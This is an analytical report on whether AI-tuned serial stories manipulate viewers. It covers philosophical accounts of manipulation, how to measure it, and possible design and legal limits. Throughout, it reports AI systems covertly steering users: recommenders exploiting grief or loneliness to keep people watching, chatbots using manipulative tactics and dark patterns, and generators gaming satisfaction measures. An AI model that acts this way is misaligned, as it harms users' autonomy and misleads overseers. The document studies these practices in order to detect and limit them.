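*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), the best-known account of the subject, distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Persuasion openly offers people reasons or incentives and leaves the choice to them, while coercion removes every acceptable option but one. In both cases, people know what is happening. The paper defines manipulation as hidden influence on a person's decisions, which usually works by exploiting a weakness such as a bias, a mood or a lack of information.

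An influence can be open even if people don't know all the details. Smokers who see a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet can guess why it is there and roughly how it works without knowing any psychology. Susser and colleagues imagine smokers finding out that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to add the pictures, hoping to turn smokers into drinkers. The influence would then have been hidden even though the pictures were visible, because it violated an assumption that people can normally rely on.

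A serial's influence on its readers is manipulative only if the influencer also intends it to stay hidden. Targeting one reader's particular weakness is not essential, but it makes the practice more worrying. In AI research, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user.

Critics object that a lot of manipulation is obvious. In an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels the trip out of guilt, though she may see what he is doing. Susser and colleagues reply that open pressure is coercion if the person can't resist it. If they can resist but don't, they have acted for bad reasons, and the decision is still theirs. This keeps the definition consistent, but it implies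 that the father has done nothing worse than offer his daughter a bad argument.

In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, a car salesman's flattery stops being manipulation once the customer sees through it, even though the salesman behaved no differently. Klenk worries that governments would then try to make the public more alert instead of restraining the salesmen. Susser and colleagues partly answer this by also judging practices. They count a strategy as a manipulative practice if a reasonable person should expect it to result in manipulation, so an app could not defend a trick by pointing to the viewers who spotted it.

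### Leading people into error

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) describes manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires, emotions or attention fall short of certain standards. By these standards, a belief should be true, a desire should be for something the person has reason to want, an emotion should fit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice.

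*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) explains that, in Noggle's version, whether someone is manipulating depends on their own view of the standards. A writer who finds a deathbed scene moving doesn't manipulate the viewers who cry at it, but one who thinks the scene deserves no tears might. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) calls Noggle's account the most significant of its kind. The account leaves companies an awkward loophole, because an executive who sincerely believes that more viewing is always good for people could hardly count as manipulating anyone into watching. Other philosophers use objective standards instead, which closes the loophole but requires somebody to decide what viewers ought to want.

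Susser and colleagues test Noggle's account with two stories about someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In one, friends openly show off the finest martinis to this person. They create a desire the person has no good reason to act on, but Susser and colleagues consider this temptation rather than manipulation. In the other, different friends secretly plan to discourage the drinking by posting articles about the calories in alcohol. The person makes the better decision and stays sober, but Susser and colleagues think these friends did manipulate the person.

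Noggle's more recent work, described in the encyclopedia, offers a reply to the first story, which is that pressure can also lead people into the mistake of choosing against their better judgment. On this view, the friends with the martinis may well be manipulating, and so may an app that gets someone to tap "next" at one in the morning after they have decided to sleep. For the second story, a defender of Noggle could say that secretly helping someone think straight is meddling but not manipulation. The encyclopedia leaves open whether pressure always works through weakness of will. Someone who gives in to a nagging colleague may have sensibly decided that peace and quiet are worth it.

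### Indifference to reasons

According to Klenk, someone manipulates if they aim to make a person do, think or feel something, and don't care whether their method shows the person a reason to do so. Even a respectable method can be manipulative if it is chosen this way. In an example Klenk borrows from Moti Gorin, a politician gives voters sound arguments only because she expects the arguments to win her the election. To apply the test to an app's notification, we can ask whether the company would have sent it even if it gave people no reason to open the app.

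Klenk first described manipulative influence as careless. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) replaces "carelessness" with "indifference", because manipulators often plan carefully, and looks at an influence's function instead of anyone's intention. The function of YouTube's "watch next" system is to keep people watching, even if no engineer wanted a particular user to see an extremist video. The system is indifferent because its goal has nothing to do with whether the video gives that user a reason to watch.

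One objection is that this account covers too much. Most selling would count as manipulation, and so would many of the ways parents get small children to behave. Klenk accepts this and replies that manipulation isn't bad by definition, so we must ask separately whether a particular case is wrong. The reply is consistent, but it makes the term much less useful for judging serials. A studio that always chose the ending that got the largest share of viewers to keep watching would be manipulating them, even when that ending was simply funnier. Klenk concedes that avoiding too broad a definition remains a key challenge.

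### Incentives, covertness and harm

Noggle, like Susser and colleagues, had deliberate human influence in mind. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines how to recognize manipulation that a system has learned without its designers wanting it. The paper uses four features (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and identifies difficulties with each.

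A system has an incentive to change people if doing so raises its reward in training. Engineers can check for one by drawing a diagram of causes. For a serial it might run:

choice of ending → viewer's curiosity, mood or habits → next episode started → reward

The system has an incentive to influence the viewer's state of mind because its choices affect that state, which in turn affects its reward. The system may not act on this incentive, since it may lack enough data or ability.

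The period over which a system is rewarded also matters. Rewarding it for months of viewing, rather than only for the next tap, gives it an incentive to build a habit. Carroll and colleagues point out that platforms have considered long-term measures partly to reduce clickbait, but that these measures also allow slower manipulation that is harder to detect. In the Chai experiments, return rates looked like a safer target than continuation, but they may be safer only against crude tricks, not against a slowly built habit. In an example close to a serial, Carroll and colleagues describe how a recommender could steer people into a lengthy video series, which they keep watching because of the time they have already invested.

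Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system works to change them. Asking them about it is unreliable, because the question itself may lead them to say yes. The developers may not know what the system is doing either.

To measure harm, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Without the app, a viewer might have slept, scrolled through TikTok or watched a different serial, and the hour looks harmful only if they would have slept. Someone also has to decide which changes in a person are bad. Carroll and colleagues note that under one broad definition of harm, any story that plays on emotions could count as harmful.

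### What can "intent" mean for an optimizer?

Suppose software generates 20 endings for an episode and keeps the one with the highest continuation rate. In that ending, the heroine answers the phone and hears her dead mother's voice. It scored highest because recently bereaved viewers couldn't stop watching. No writer chose it for that reason, and nobody at the company knows why it worked. Did anyone intend to exploit grief?

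Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects an objective. They don't mean that it is conscious. Under one test they describe, which Henry Ashton based on criminal law, a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe the result, predicts that its action will cause it, and benefits from it.

The software arguably passes this test for the result "the viewer continues". It had 19 other endings to choose from, the logs record who continued, a reward model predicted a high continuation rate, and the software's score rises when viewers continue. It fails the test for the result "the ending exploits grief", unless something inside it represents grief. An intention to keep people watching is therefore much easier to find than an intention to do so by a particular trick.

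Carroll and colleagues also describe a test of whether a system would change its behavior if its actions had different effects. If the software dropped the phone call after bereaved viewers stopped responding to it, the call was there because of its effect on them. That would be enough to give the call a function in Klenk's sense.

Ignoring intent altogether would make the definition too broad, because a system that tries things at random will sometimes do something covert and harmful by accident. For example, a bandit algorithm might show the phone call to 50 people while it is still exploring. Its behavior becomes a settled pattern if it then shows the call to five million people because the call worked on the first 50.

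The encyclopedia gives several ways to handle such cases: manipulation needs no intent, algorithms can't manipulate because they lack intent, they manipulate only in a looser sense, or the fault lies with designers who took too little care. The last option suits serial platforms best, because people there choose the measure, approve the tests and see the results. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that someone can manipulate by aiming at a result while being reckless about how they get it. A company fits this description if it tells software to use whatever endings get more readers to continue.

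The company's responsibility also changes once it learns more. If a report shows that the phone call works mainly on bereaved people and the company keeps using it, the company has now chosen the tactic, even though software found it. If the definition of manipulation required deliberate intent and excluded recklessness, the company would benefit from not commissioning the report.

### Applying the accounts to the four cases

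| Case | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Leading into error (Noggle) | Indifference to reasons (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cliffhanger, later resolved | No | Usually no | Only if chosen just to keep people watching |
| Paywall at the peak, price in tokens | Timing: no. Unclear price: probably yes | Yes, if meant to make people misjudge the cost | Yes, if chosen just because it sells |
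| Ending changed for a viewer likely to leave | Yes, unless viewers know that endings adapt | Depends on the new ending | Yes |
| Plot aimed at detected loneliness | Yes | Yes, if meant to produce misplaced feelings | Yes |

Ordinary cliffhangers mostly don't count as manipulation. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar case, Uber's practice of lining up a driver's next ride before the current one ends, which they compare to automatic queuing on Netflix. They judge that it isn't obviously manipulative, because drivers may feel pressured but not tricked, though it may be objectionable for other reasons. A viewer who expects episode 13 to open the envelope is also right, so the cliffhanger creates no false belief. But under Klenk's test, a cliffhanger would pass if a writer chose it because the story needed it, and an identical one would fail if software chose it only for its continuation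 rate.

The timing and the price of the token paywall need separate judgments. Anyone can see that the app is asking for money at an exciting moment. Some people in Mandler and colleagues' pilot study felt manipulated by a paywall, but on the hidden-influence account it matters whether they were tricked or only pressured. The price is harder to defend, because listing it as "67 tokens" an episode makes the total hard to see. If a token costs one cent and 71 episodes remain, finishing the series costs $47.57. A company might have a good reason to sell tokens, such as avoiding a card fee on every small payment, but that doesn't explain leaving out the price in money.

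The three accounts disagree most about the personal ending. Suppose a viewer is bored with the romance, so the app replaces a kiss with a car chase, and the viewer enjoys it. This isn't manipulation on Noggle's account, because enjoying a car chase isn't an error. On Susser and colleagues' account, it is manipulation if the company means to keep viewers believing that everyone sees the same episode. Telling viewers that the app changes endings when it expects them to leave would remove that objection. The change would still be manipulative on Klenk's account, because the company chose the chase only to stop the viewer leaving. If the new ending instead promised the return of a dead character who never appears, it would be manipulative on all three accounts.

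The plot for the lonely viewer resembles a case that Susser and colleagues discuss. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about reaching teenagers with advertising when they felt insecure or worthless. Facebook called the report misleading and denied using these insights to target advertisements. Susser and colleagues call the reported practice manipulative "beyond any doubt", because it was hidden, aimed at individuals and designed to exploit a weakness. A serial could do the same by giving a lonely viewer a character who looks into the camera and says that everyone always leaves.

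Even here, the content and the motive matter. A story about friendship might comfort a lonely person, and the feelings it produced would be appropriate. Someone who recommends a novel to a grieving friend also uses what they know about that friend's emotions, but they do so openly and for the friend's sake, and they don't earn more the longer the friend reads.

### The defence from consent and enjoyment

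The best case for tuning stories to hold attention starts from the fact that people want fiction to move them. They watch melodrama to gasp and cry, and they know its makers are trying to make them do so. The encyclopedia suggests that playing on emotions in drama may not be wrong, much as misdirection isn't wrong in a game. People can also consent to being influenced outside fiction. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone asking a recommendation system to get them to learn more mathematics.

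Continued viewing is also some evidence of value. A person who has watched 30 episodes probably knows better than any critic whether the next one is worth a minute. If an ending keeps more people watching, the simplest explanation is often that they liked it. On this view, tuning just measures what audiences want, which editors have always tried to guess.

There is also a danger in calling too many things manipulation. The encyclopedia reports Sarah Skwire's criticism that two economists described many sales practices as manipulative because they found the customers' choices irrational. People who would never watch a story about a secret billionaire janitor risk making the same mistake about those who do.

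This defence works for ordinary cliffhangers and any tuning that makes a story funnier, clearer or better paced. It is weaker when the only evidence of enjoyment is that people stayed. The companion apps' manipulative replies kept users talking longer, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. In Bao's model, many viewers watched a microdrama that left them worse off. Free choice doesn't settle the question either, since Klenk and Hancock argue that a person can be manipulated while fully autonomous.

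What viewers say they want is evidence too. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask people how much time they would like to spend on it next month and use the answers in making recommendations. If someone says five hours and watches for 30, the extra 25 are poor evidence of consent, but the company has an obvious interest in giving more weight to the hours watched than to the answer.

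### What private data and endless episodes change

Someone who chooses to watch a melodrama consents to what they can reasonably expect from one. A novelist can rely on weaknesses that nearly everyone shares, such as curiosity about an unopened envelope. Susser and colleagues distinguish these from weaknesses that come from a person's own history, habits or circumstances. A platform can discover these personal weaknesses from data, sometimes before the person has noticed them. Choosing to watch a sad story about divorce doesn't give the app permission to work out that the viewer is getting divorced.

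Adapting a story to each person also makes it harder for viewers to warn one another. If millions of people see the same trick, some will complain and reviewers will point it out, but nobody can warn a viewer about an ending that no one else has seen. Carroll and colleagues cite the scholar Willis's warning that companies personalizing advertisements may produce too many versions to monitor or recover later. A serial platform that generates endings on demand could similarly struggle to establish what a particular viewer saw.

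Hidden testing is not always manipulation, since a random test may well give a viewer the gentler of two endings. But repeated tests can find weaknesses in viewers that nobody has identified, and then even an honest company can't explain why an ending works. By the reasoning in the cigarette example, the company could instead tell viewers that it tests endings and keeps the ones after which most people continue, which might be enough to stop the influence from being hidden. Klenk would be less satisfied. In one of Klenk's examples, a Twitter user knows that her feed favors posts that provoke her emotions, but she still becomes more resentful. Similarly, telling viewers about the tests wouldn't necessarily make the endings easier to resist.

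An ordinary cliffhanger is defensible because the answer arrives, and an endless supply of episodes weakens that defence. If software keeps extending a 60-episode series and postpones the main answer each time, viewers agreed to watch on a false assumption about when the story would end. Soap operas also run for years, but their viewers know this when they start. Ending an episode on a half-open envelope is ordinary storytelling if the next episode shows what is inside. It is close to a false promise if the software will reveal the contents only when the continuation rate starts to fall.

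## How could manipulative engagement be measured?

The philosophers' definitions depend on what a company hides or intends, or on whether it cares about viewers' reasons, and viewing logs show none of this. A test of a serial has to rely on countable signs, such as episodes a viewer didn't plan to watch or promised plot developments that never happen. Most of the methods below come from research on social media and chatbots, and nobody appears to have tried them on an AI-made serial.

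### Why watch time can't settle it

A party host who finds the bowl of potato chips empty may conclude that the guests want more. Some do, but others were hoping someone would take the bowl away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use this example to introduce a model in which each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self sometimes grabs the next item before the reflective self can decide. Four quantities determine what happens:

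- *v* is the average value of an item while the reflective self still wants more.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the person could do in that time.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item makes the impulsive self take another. The researchers call this "moreishness".

For someone who uses the platform, the averages per visit are:

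- items watched = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In both formulas, the first part covers the items the person wants, and the second covers the extra ones they watch after they have had enough. Suppose *v* is 1.5 and *W* is 1. A microdrama app then tries two ways of improving on its original series:

| Invented series | *q* | *p* | Episodes per visit | Net value |
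|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

An A/B test on watch time would score the two new series equally, though one is worth seven times as much to the viewer. If the app raises *p* further, until visits reach 15 episodes, the net value falls to zero and the viewer gives up the app. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self knows how much time a typical visit will take. The naive viewers in Bao's model don't know this, so they would keep using the app.

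A plot that is hard to leave may also be more fun, so moreishness isn't always bad. If *v* rises with *p*, from 1.5 to a maximum of 2, while *q* stays at 0.90, the net value climbs to about 6.5 at 11 episodes a visit, then falls to zero at about 19. More viewing changes from a good sign to a bad one at 11 episodes, but that point can't be found from the logs.

The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy, but it wrongly treats what they do as what they want. A real company also earns money from the extra episodes. The model fits feeds better than serials because it draws every item independently from the same pool. In a serial, the answer in episode 13 is valuable because episode 12 raised the question.

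Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed people what they wanted. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

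Twitter's own experiments found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. But users in the study rated its tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones, roughly the gap between the 50th and 52nd percentiles. They rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranked tweets also expressed much more anger (0.47 standard deviations). Together, these results show that a feed can clearly increase the time people spend while giving them only slightly more of what they say they want. The study took a single snapshot of a fairly young group of users, so it doesn't show long-term effects.

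An equivalent test for a serial would need a baseline like the chronological feed, such as a version of the same story that wasn't tuned for retention.

### Asking and observing viewers

Five measures come closer than watch time to what viewers want.

| Measure | Question or formula | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned viewing | Episodes watched − episodes planned at the start | Stating a plan may change how much people watch |
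| Later regret | "How much do you regret the time you spent watching?" (1–7, asked the next day) | People may report the regret they think they ought to feel |
| Willingness to pay for a limit | The smallest payment a person would take instead of a tool that limits viewing | People who don't see a problem won't pay to fix it |
| Effect of a forced break | Continuation rate without a break − continuation rate with one | Some people leave because the break annoys them |
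| Overspending | Amount spent − budget stated at the first paywall, or zero if they stayed within it | It misses everyone who watches free |

*Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for measuring intentions. Over a week, 21 people, mostly undergraduates, answered short surveys after 1,445 social media sessions. One question was "Compared with what you had intended before this session started, did you spend...", with answers from 1 (much less) to 7 (much more). The answers correlated with regret at 0.48, compared with only 0.20 for session length. When the researchers put both into one model, the estimated effect of length fell by half, while that of the answers hardly changed.

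However, participants reported their intentions and regret in the same survey, after the session. Someone annoyed at having wasted an evening may remember a stricter plan than they had. Asking beforehand solves this but may turn a vague idea into a commitment. A researcher can check for this by asking only a random half of viewers for a plan and comparing how much the two halves watch. Bao avoided the question by treating token packages as plans. No version of the measure can distinguish a lapse of self-control from a sensible change of mind about a story that turned out better than expected.

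Regret has the opposite weakness, since it depends on things outside the story. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, people regretted night-time sessions about 0.3 points more than daytime ones of the same length. A serial people mostly watch in bed would therefore score worse than an identical one watched at lunch. Regret was also only weakly related to how meaningful people found a session (−0.18), so a survey should ask about both.

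The timing of the question matters too. Right after a cliffhanger, viewers may be too absorbed to judge, and by the next week they may have forgotten. In *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2024), 17 people looked through screenshots of their own phone use at the end of each day and marked the sessions they regretted. They most regretted unintentional use and, within social media apps, content that an algorithm had recommended. For a serial, the next morning is probably a good time to ask, because by then viewers know how staying up late affected them.

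The amount people will pay for a limit on their own use shows how much they value help with self-control. Allcott and colleagues offered people a series of choices between the screen-time tool and different sums of money, and the sum at which someone switched to the money showed what the tool was worth to them. Critics of such measures say people may accept a limit to please the researcher, or because they are confused. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept using the limits for 12 weeks, and that a second method implied even larger self-control problems.

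More seriously, the measure may miss the people who need it most. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) cites a 2019 finding that people whose preferences are least consistent over time are the least likely to ask for a commitment. A price near zero can therefore mean either that viewers are in control or that they don't realize they aren't.

A forced break can provide a measure that doesn't depend on self-knowledge. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people who still want to watch will return after the break, and people who were watching only on impulse will leave. If 80% of viewers normally continue and 60% continue after a break, the 20-point difference is a rough sign of moreishness. Ahmed and colleagues describe a related experiment with 280 people, in which an app added a short wait and a chance to cancel whenever someone opened a distracting app. Openings of those apps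 fell by 57% over six weeks.

With serials, the result would depend on where the break falls. Viewers might sit through a break after a cliffhanger because they are desperate to know what happens, so a small drop wouldn't prove they were choosing freely. The test should place breaks at random after tense and calm endings.

Overspending against a stated budget is the simplest of the five measures. It would also detect overspending that Bao's comparison with the cheapest packages misses, since a viewer can buy tokens at the lowest price and still spend money needed for rent. But Caixin Global's *Micro Drama Platforms Knock Down Paywalls as Viewers Lose Interest* (2025) reports that platforms in China are moving to free series, which makes the measure less relevant there.

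### Auditing the script

An auditor can also examine the serial itself by having two readers record the question each episode ending raises and where, if anywhere, the script answers it. In a hypothetical example, they might do this for a 60-episode series with ten free episodes.

| Audit measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Endings left unresolved | 56 of the 59 before the finale | 95% |
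| Delay from question to answer | Answer episode − question episode, median | 1 episode |
| Promises never kept | 4 of the 56 questions | 7% |
| Promises never kept in episodes 8 to 12, around the paywall | 4 of 5 | 80% |

The first result is of little use, because almost every serial leaves its endings open. The median delay can look harmless even when one question goes unanswered for 40 episodes, so the auditor should publish the whole range. If a serial is still running, the auditor must keep its unanswered questions in the count, recorded as, for example, "open after 20 episodes". Otherwise, a serial that never answers its hardest questions will appear to answer everything quickly.

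The last row is the most damaging because bad writing could explain a few loose ends, but would not easily explain why all of them fall where viewers decide whether to pay. To judge pressure at the paywall properly, the auditor also needs recordings of the app, which show whether the price appears in money, whether there is a countdown, and whether the next episode contains the previewed scene.

Language models could do much of this reading, but people have to check their work. The score based on guessing a story's ending would help locate reveals, though a surprising reveal can still answer the question the story raised. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of chatbots, reports that its two model judges ranked results similarly, with correlations as high as 0.80, and presents this as a cautionary finding. Two judges can rank serials identically and still disagree about how often each one breaks its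 promises. For example, one judge might find broken promises in 5%, 10% and 15% of three serials' endings, while the other finds them in 40%, 50% and 60%.

Even a perfect audit shows only what is in the text. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments run at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. A chatbot tried to shift people's views on public policy, investments or food supplements. The researchers gave two versions of the chatbot the same hidden goal, but told only one to use manipulative tactics.

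The researchers counted manipulative tactics in the policy conversations and found at least one in 30.3% of the first version's replies, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or actions on policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, and maligning other groups with more. In the investment and supplement conversations, however, instructions to manipulate increased some effects. A serial script with twice as many manipulative tactics may therefore not hold viewers twice as well, and could even put them off.

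### What the chatbot tests measure

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests language models for "dark patterns", designs that steer people against their own intentions. It gave 14 models 660 prompts in six categories, and three of those models judged all the replies. Dark patterns appeared in 48% of replies on average. The rates ranged from 13% for sycophancy to 79% for "sneaking", which is changing a text's meaning while summarizing or rephrasing it.

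The "user retention" category, which scored 77%, measures whether a chatbot tries to build a sense of friendship with the user, especially by misrepresenting what it is. No real users took part, so despite the category's name, the score doesn't show whether anyone stayed longer or came back. The researchers also wrote the prompts to provoke bad behavior, so 48% is not the rate in ordinary conversation. The models tested are also now old.

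Newer tests follow longer conversations. In *CoMPASS*, eight models talk to simulated users who become more attached to them over 12 turns, and judges score how much each model encourages the attachment. The 800 transcripts cover four kinds of user and five ways a conversation can develop. *CogManip* (2026) covers 15 manipulation strategies, including false urgency, encouraging dependency and emotional blackmail.

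These categories don't transfer well to fiction. "Please don't leave me" puts pressure on the user when a chatbot says it to them, but it is ordinary dialogue when an heiress in a story says it to her fiancé. Similarly, a ten-second countdown is a sales tactic on a token offer but a plot device on a fictional bomb. A test that scored each line separately would flag the harmless dialogue and miss a promise made in episode 10 and broken in episode 11. It would also miss anything the app does between episodes.

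The experiment in *AI Watchdog* (2026) has the design that would transfer best to serials. People plan a trip or research a presentation with a chatbot that tries five dark patterns in each task, at set points in the conversation. After each one, the person makes a choice that the researchers can record. Other choices have no dark pattern before them, so people don't learn to expect one. Researchers could similarly place honest cliffhangers, false promises and calm endings at set episodes of a serial and record who continues after each.

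Measuring manipulative engagement would still require real viewers. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,035 people talked to chatbots, some of them manipulative. Language models then predicted how far each person's beliefs had moved. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was only about 0.3 to 0.5, which accounts for at most a quarter of the variation between people.

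### An experiment with three versions

A direct test of retention tuning would randomly assign viewers to serials that differ only in how a company tuned or presented them. Suppose a company uses a generator to write two versions of a 60-episode serial from each of 20 premises. It tunes one version on the predicted continuation rate and the other on how glad earlier viewers said they were, the next day, to have watched. One group of viewers watches each version, and a third group watches the same retention-tuned episodes as the first. Each episode starts automatically after the last, except that the third group's app stops after every tenth episode and waits for viewers to choose whether to go on.

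The researchers recruit 3,000 people and assign 1,000 to each version, spread evenly across the premises. Everything is free, so the paywall can't affect the results. The app asks half the people in each group how many episodes they plan to watch in the first sitting. The next day, the researchers ask everyone about regret and count an answer of 5 or more out of 7 as regret.

**All the results in this table are invented.**

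| | Retention-tuned | Satisfaction-tuned | Retention-tuned with stopping points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the series | 30% | 24% | 25% |
| Episodes planned for the first sitting | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Episodes watched in the first sitting | 27 | 19 | 20 |
| Unplanned episodes | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Regretted watching | 34% | 22% | 25% |
| Came back after 30 days | 18% | 21% | 19% |

Compared with satisfaction tuning, retention tuning raises the series completion rate by 6 percentage points, adds 8 unplanned episodes, and raises regret by 12 points. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two of these percentages is about 4 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the gaps in completion and regret. It could easily explain the 3-point gap in the return rate. The margins would be wider if results varied a lot from one premise to another.

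A company that looked only at completion would choose the retention-tuned version. Adding stopping points to that version would lower completion by 5 points, but it would also remove 7 unplanned episodes and lower regret by 9 points.

Because the app assigned the versions at random, these results would show that the choice of tuning target raised both completion and regret among these viewers. Using 20 premises guards against one version happening to get a better plot. Since the episodes were identical, the stopping points would also show that uninterrupted play caused part of the regret. The researchers would need a fourth group to find out whether stopping points help a satisfaction-tuned serial as much.

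The results would not prove manipulation, because an honest thriller can also keep people up late and leave them regretting it the next day. If the script audit found more broken promises in the retention-tuned serials, the researchers could replace only those endings with honest ones and repeat the comparison. A fall in regret would then suggest that the false promises had contributed to it. Results from a single series would also not show compulsive use.

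The regret result also favors the satisfaction-tuned version somewhat unfairly, because its generator learned from answers to a very similar question. Unplanned viewing is a more independent check.

Missing answers could also bias the comparison. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 people in the retention-tuned group reply, and 34% of them report regret. The true figure for the whole group could be anywhere from 27% to 47%, depending on how the other 200 felt. People who deleted the app in disgust may be the least likely to reply, so the researchers should contact them outside the app and pay them for answering. They should also compare everyone assigned to each group, including those who quit, because the people who finish a dull serial are probably its biggest fans.

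### Differences among viewers

The 12-point rise in regret could mean that tuning harmed many people slightly or a few people a lot. If it raised regret by 60 points among a fifth of viewers and not at all among the rest, the average rise would still be 12 points. Allcott and colleagues found that self-control problems vary widely between people, which makes an uneven effect plausible.

Researchers can't observe how one person would have reacted to both versions, but they can compare the versions within groups they define beforehand, such as people who have tried and failed to watch less. This takes a much larger sample. With 200 such people assigned to each version, the margin of error on the difference in regret is about 9 points, so researchers could miss a moderate effect.

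Sorting people into vulnerable and resilient types would also miss how much each person's regret varies from session to session. In Ahmed and colleagues' data, about 80% of the variation in regret was between sessions of the same person, and only 20% was between people. That split is uncertain with 21 participants, but it suggests measuring when viewers are vulnerable as well as who is vulnerable.

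Results from one country may not apply in another either. Akbulut and colleagues found that Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. A test of microdramas on American viewers would be weak evidence about the much larger audience in China.

### Who has the data?

Outsiders can measure some of this without a platform's help. Milli and colleagues copied the ranked tweets with a browser extension, which works for a website but not for a phone app. Ahmed and colleagues' software recorded only when people opened and closed each app, so it could show that someone spent 40 minutes on ReelShort but not which episodes they watched.

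Guo and colleagues' software took a screenshot every five seconds, or 12 to 18 for a typical microdrama episode. That is enough to identify the episode and record the price at the paywall. The software also captures private messages and anything else on the screen, which limits how many people will volunteer.

Screenshots show only the ending a viewer saw. Only the company knows which other endings existed, what score it used to choose between them, and whether it assigned them at random. An independent researcher would need those records, along with the time each episode started and whether the viewer tapped to start it or the app continued by itself. The company could supply these records under random codes instead of names, though a detailed viewing history can still be sensitive.

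### When the measure becomes the target

A company that knows how it will be measured can improve its score without improving its serials. If auditors count unplanned episodes, the app can suggest "I'll watch all 60" as the default plan, so that watching every episode counts as planned. If they measure regret, the company can send the survey just after a happy ending, and only to people who still use the app. If they count unanswered questions, a generator can end episode 12 on a terrifying phone call and reveal at the start of episode 13 that it was a wrong number. The question would then count as answered after one episode, even though the viewer had been cheated.

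Kran and colleagues suggest training models on *DarkBench* to remove dark patterns. This may well improve the models, but a good score on the same 660 prompts would then be poor evidence of improvement. Testers would need prompts that the developers hadn't seen.

Honest optimization can also go wrong. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed became less angry, but the tweets that disappeared were mainly from users' political opponents. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the surest way to eliminate regretted viewing is to eliminate viewing. In the earlier example where moreish plots were also more fun, an app that avoided every unwanted episode would give viewers a net value of 5, when 6.5 was possible.

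One protection is to keep some measures out of the tuning. A company could train on next-day satisfaction while an outside group tracks unplanned viewing and asks its own questions at times the company can't predict. If reported satisfaction kept rising for months and the outside measures didn't improve, the most likely explanation would be that the generator had learned to raise survey scores without serving viewers better.

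## Which design changes and legal rules could limit it?

Some limits don't require anyone to judge whether a serial is manipulative. For example, an app can wait for a tap before it plays the next episode, or show its prices in dollars. Trials of such changes have covered television streaming, social media and games, but not AI-made serials. Current laws cover some of these features, mostly to protect children. The European Union has proposed going further for adults.

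### Turning off autoplay

The closest experiment to one on serial stories involved Netflix. In 2025, Brennan Schaffner and colleagues reported on 76 American subscribers, some of whom switched autoplay off. This reduced their average daily viewing and average session length. A Netflix viewer finishes perhaps two episodes in an evening, while a microdrama viewer finishes one every minute or two. Switching autoplay off could have a larger effect on microdramas, because viewers have more chances to stop, or a smaller one, because it is easy to agree to one more minute.

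Some people dislike autoplay, though watching less is not necessarily an improvement. For *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*, Lukoff, Liao and colleagues (2021) surveyed 120 American users, who said that autoplay and recommendations undermined their sense of control, while search and playlists supported it. A serial resembles both a playlist and autoplay, because the viewer chose the series but may not have chosen to watch 40 episodes of it tonight. An app could autoplay episodes within a series and stop at the end instead of starting another series. That would respect the viewer's choice of story but wouldn't help someone who meant to stop at episode 12.

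Changing what an app suggests next may only send people to another part of the app. In *WatchLens* (2026), an experiment with human-made videos, 30 students each spent two days with suggestions similar to the current video and two days with more varied ones. With varied suggestions, they returned to the main feed more often but left the platform at about the same rate.

Apps funded by advertising would lose the most from an autoplay ban, because autoplay earns them money even after the viewer falls asleep. Viewers who want the whole series would have to tap 59 times. They could avoid this by turning autoplay back on, which a company could encourage by asking them every night.

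### Pauses and time limits

Chan suggests a pause before the next episode. Its effect depends heavily on how often it comes. Suppose each pause leads 2% of the remaining viewers to stop. If a 60-episode series has a pause after every tenth episode, five in all, about 90% of those who would have finished still do. With a pause after every episode, only about 30% do. A rule that required pauses without specifying how often could therefore do a company almost no harm or ruin it.

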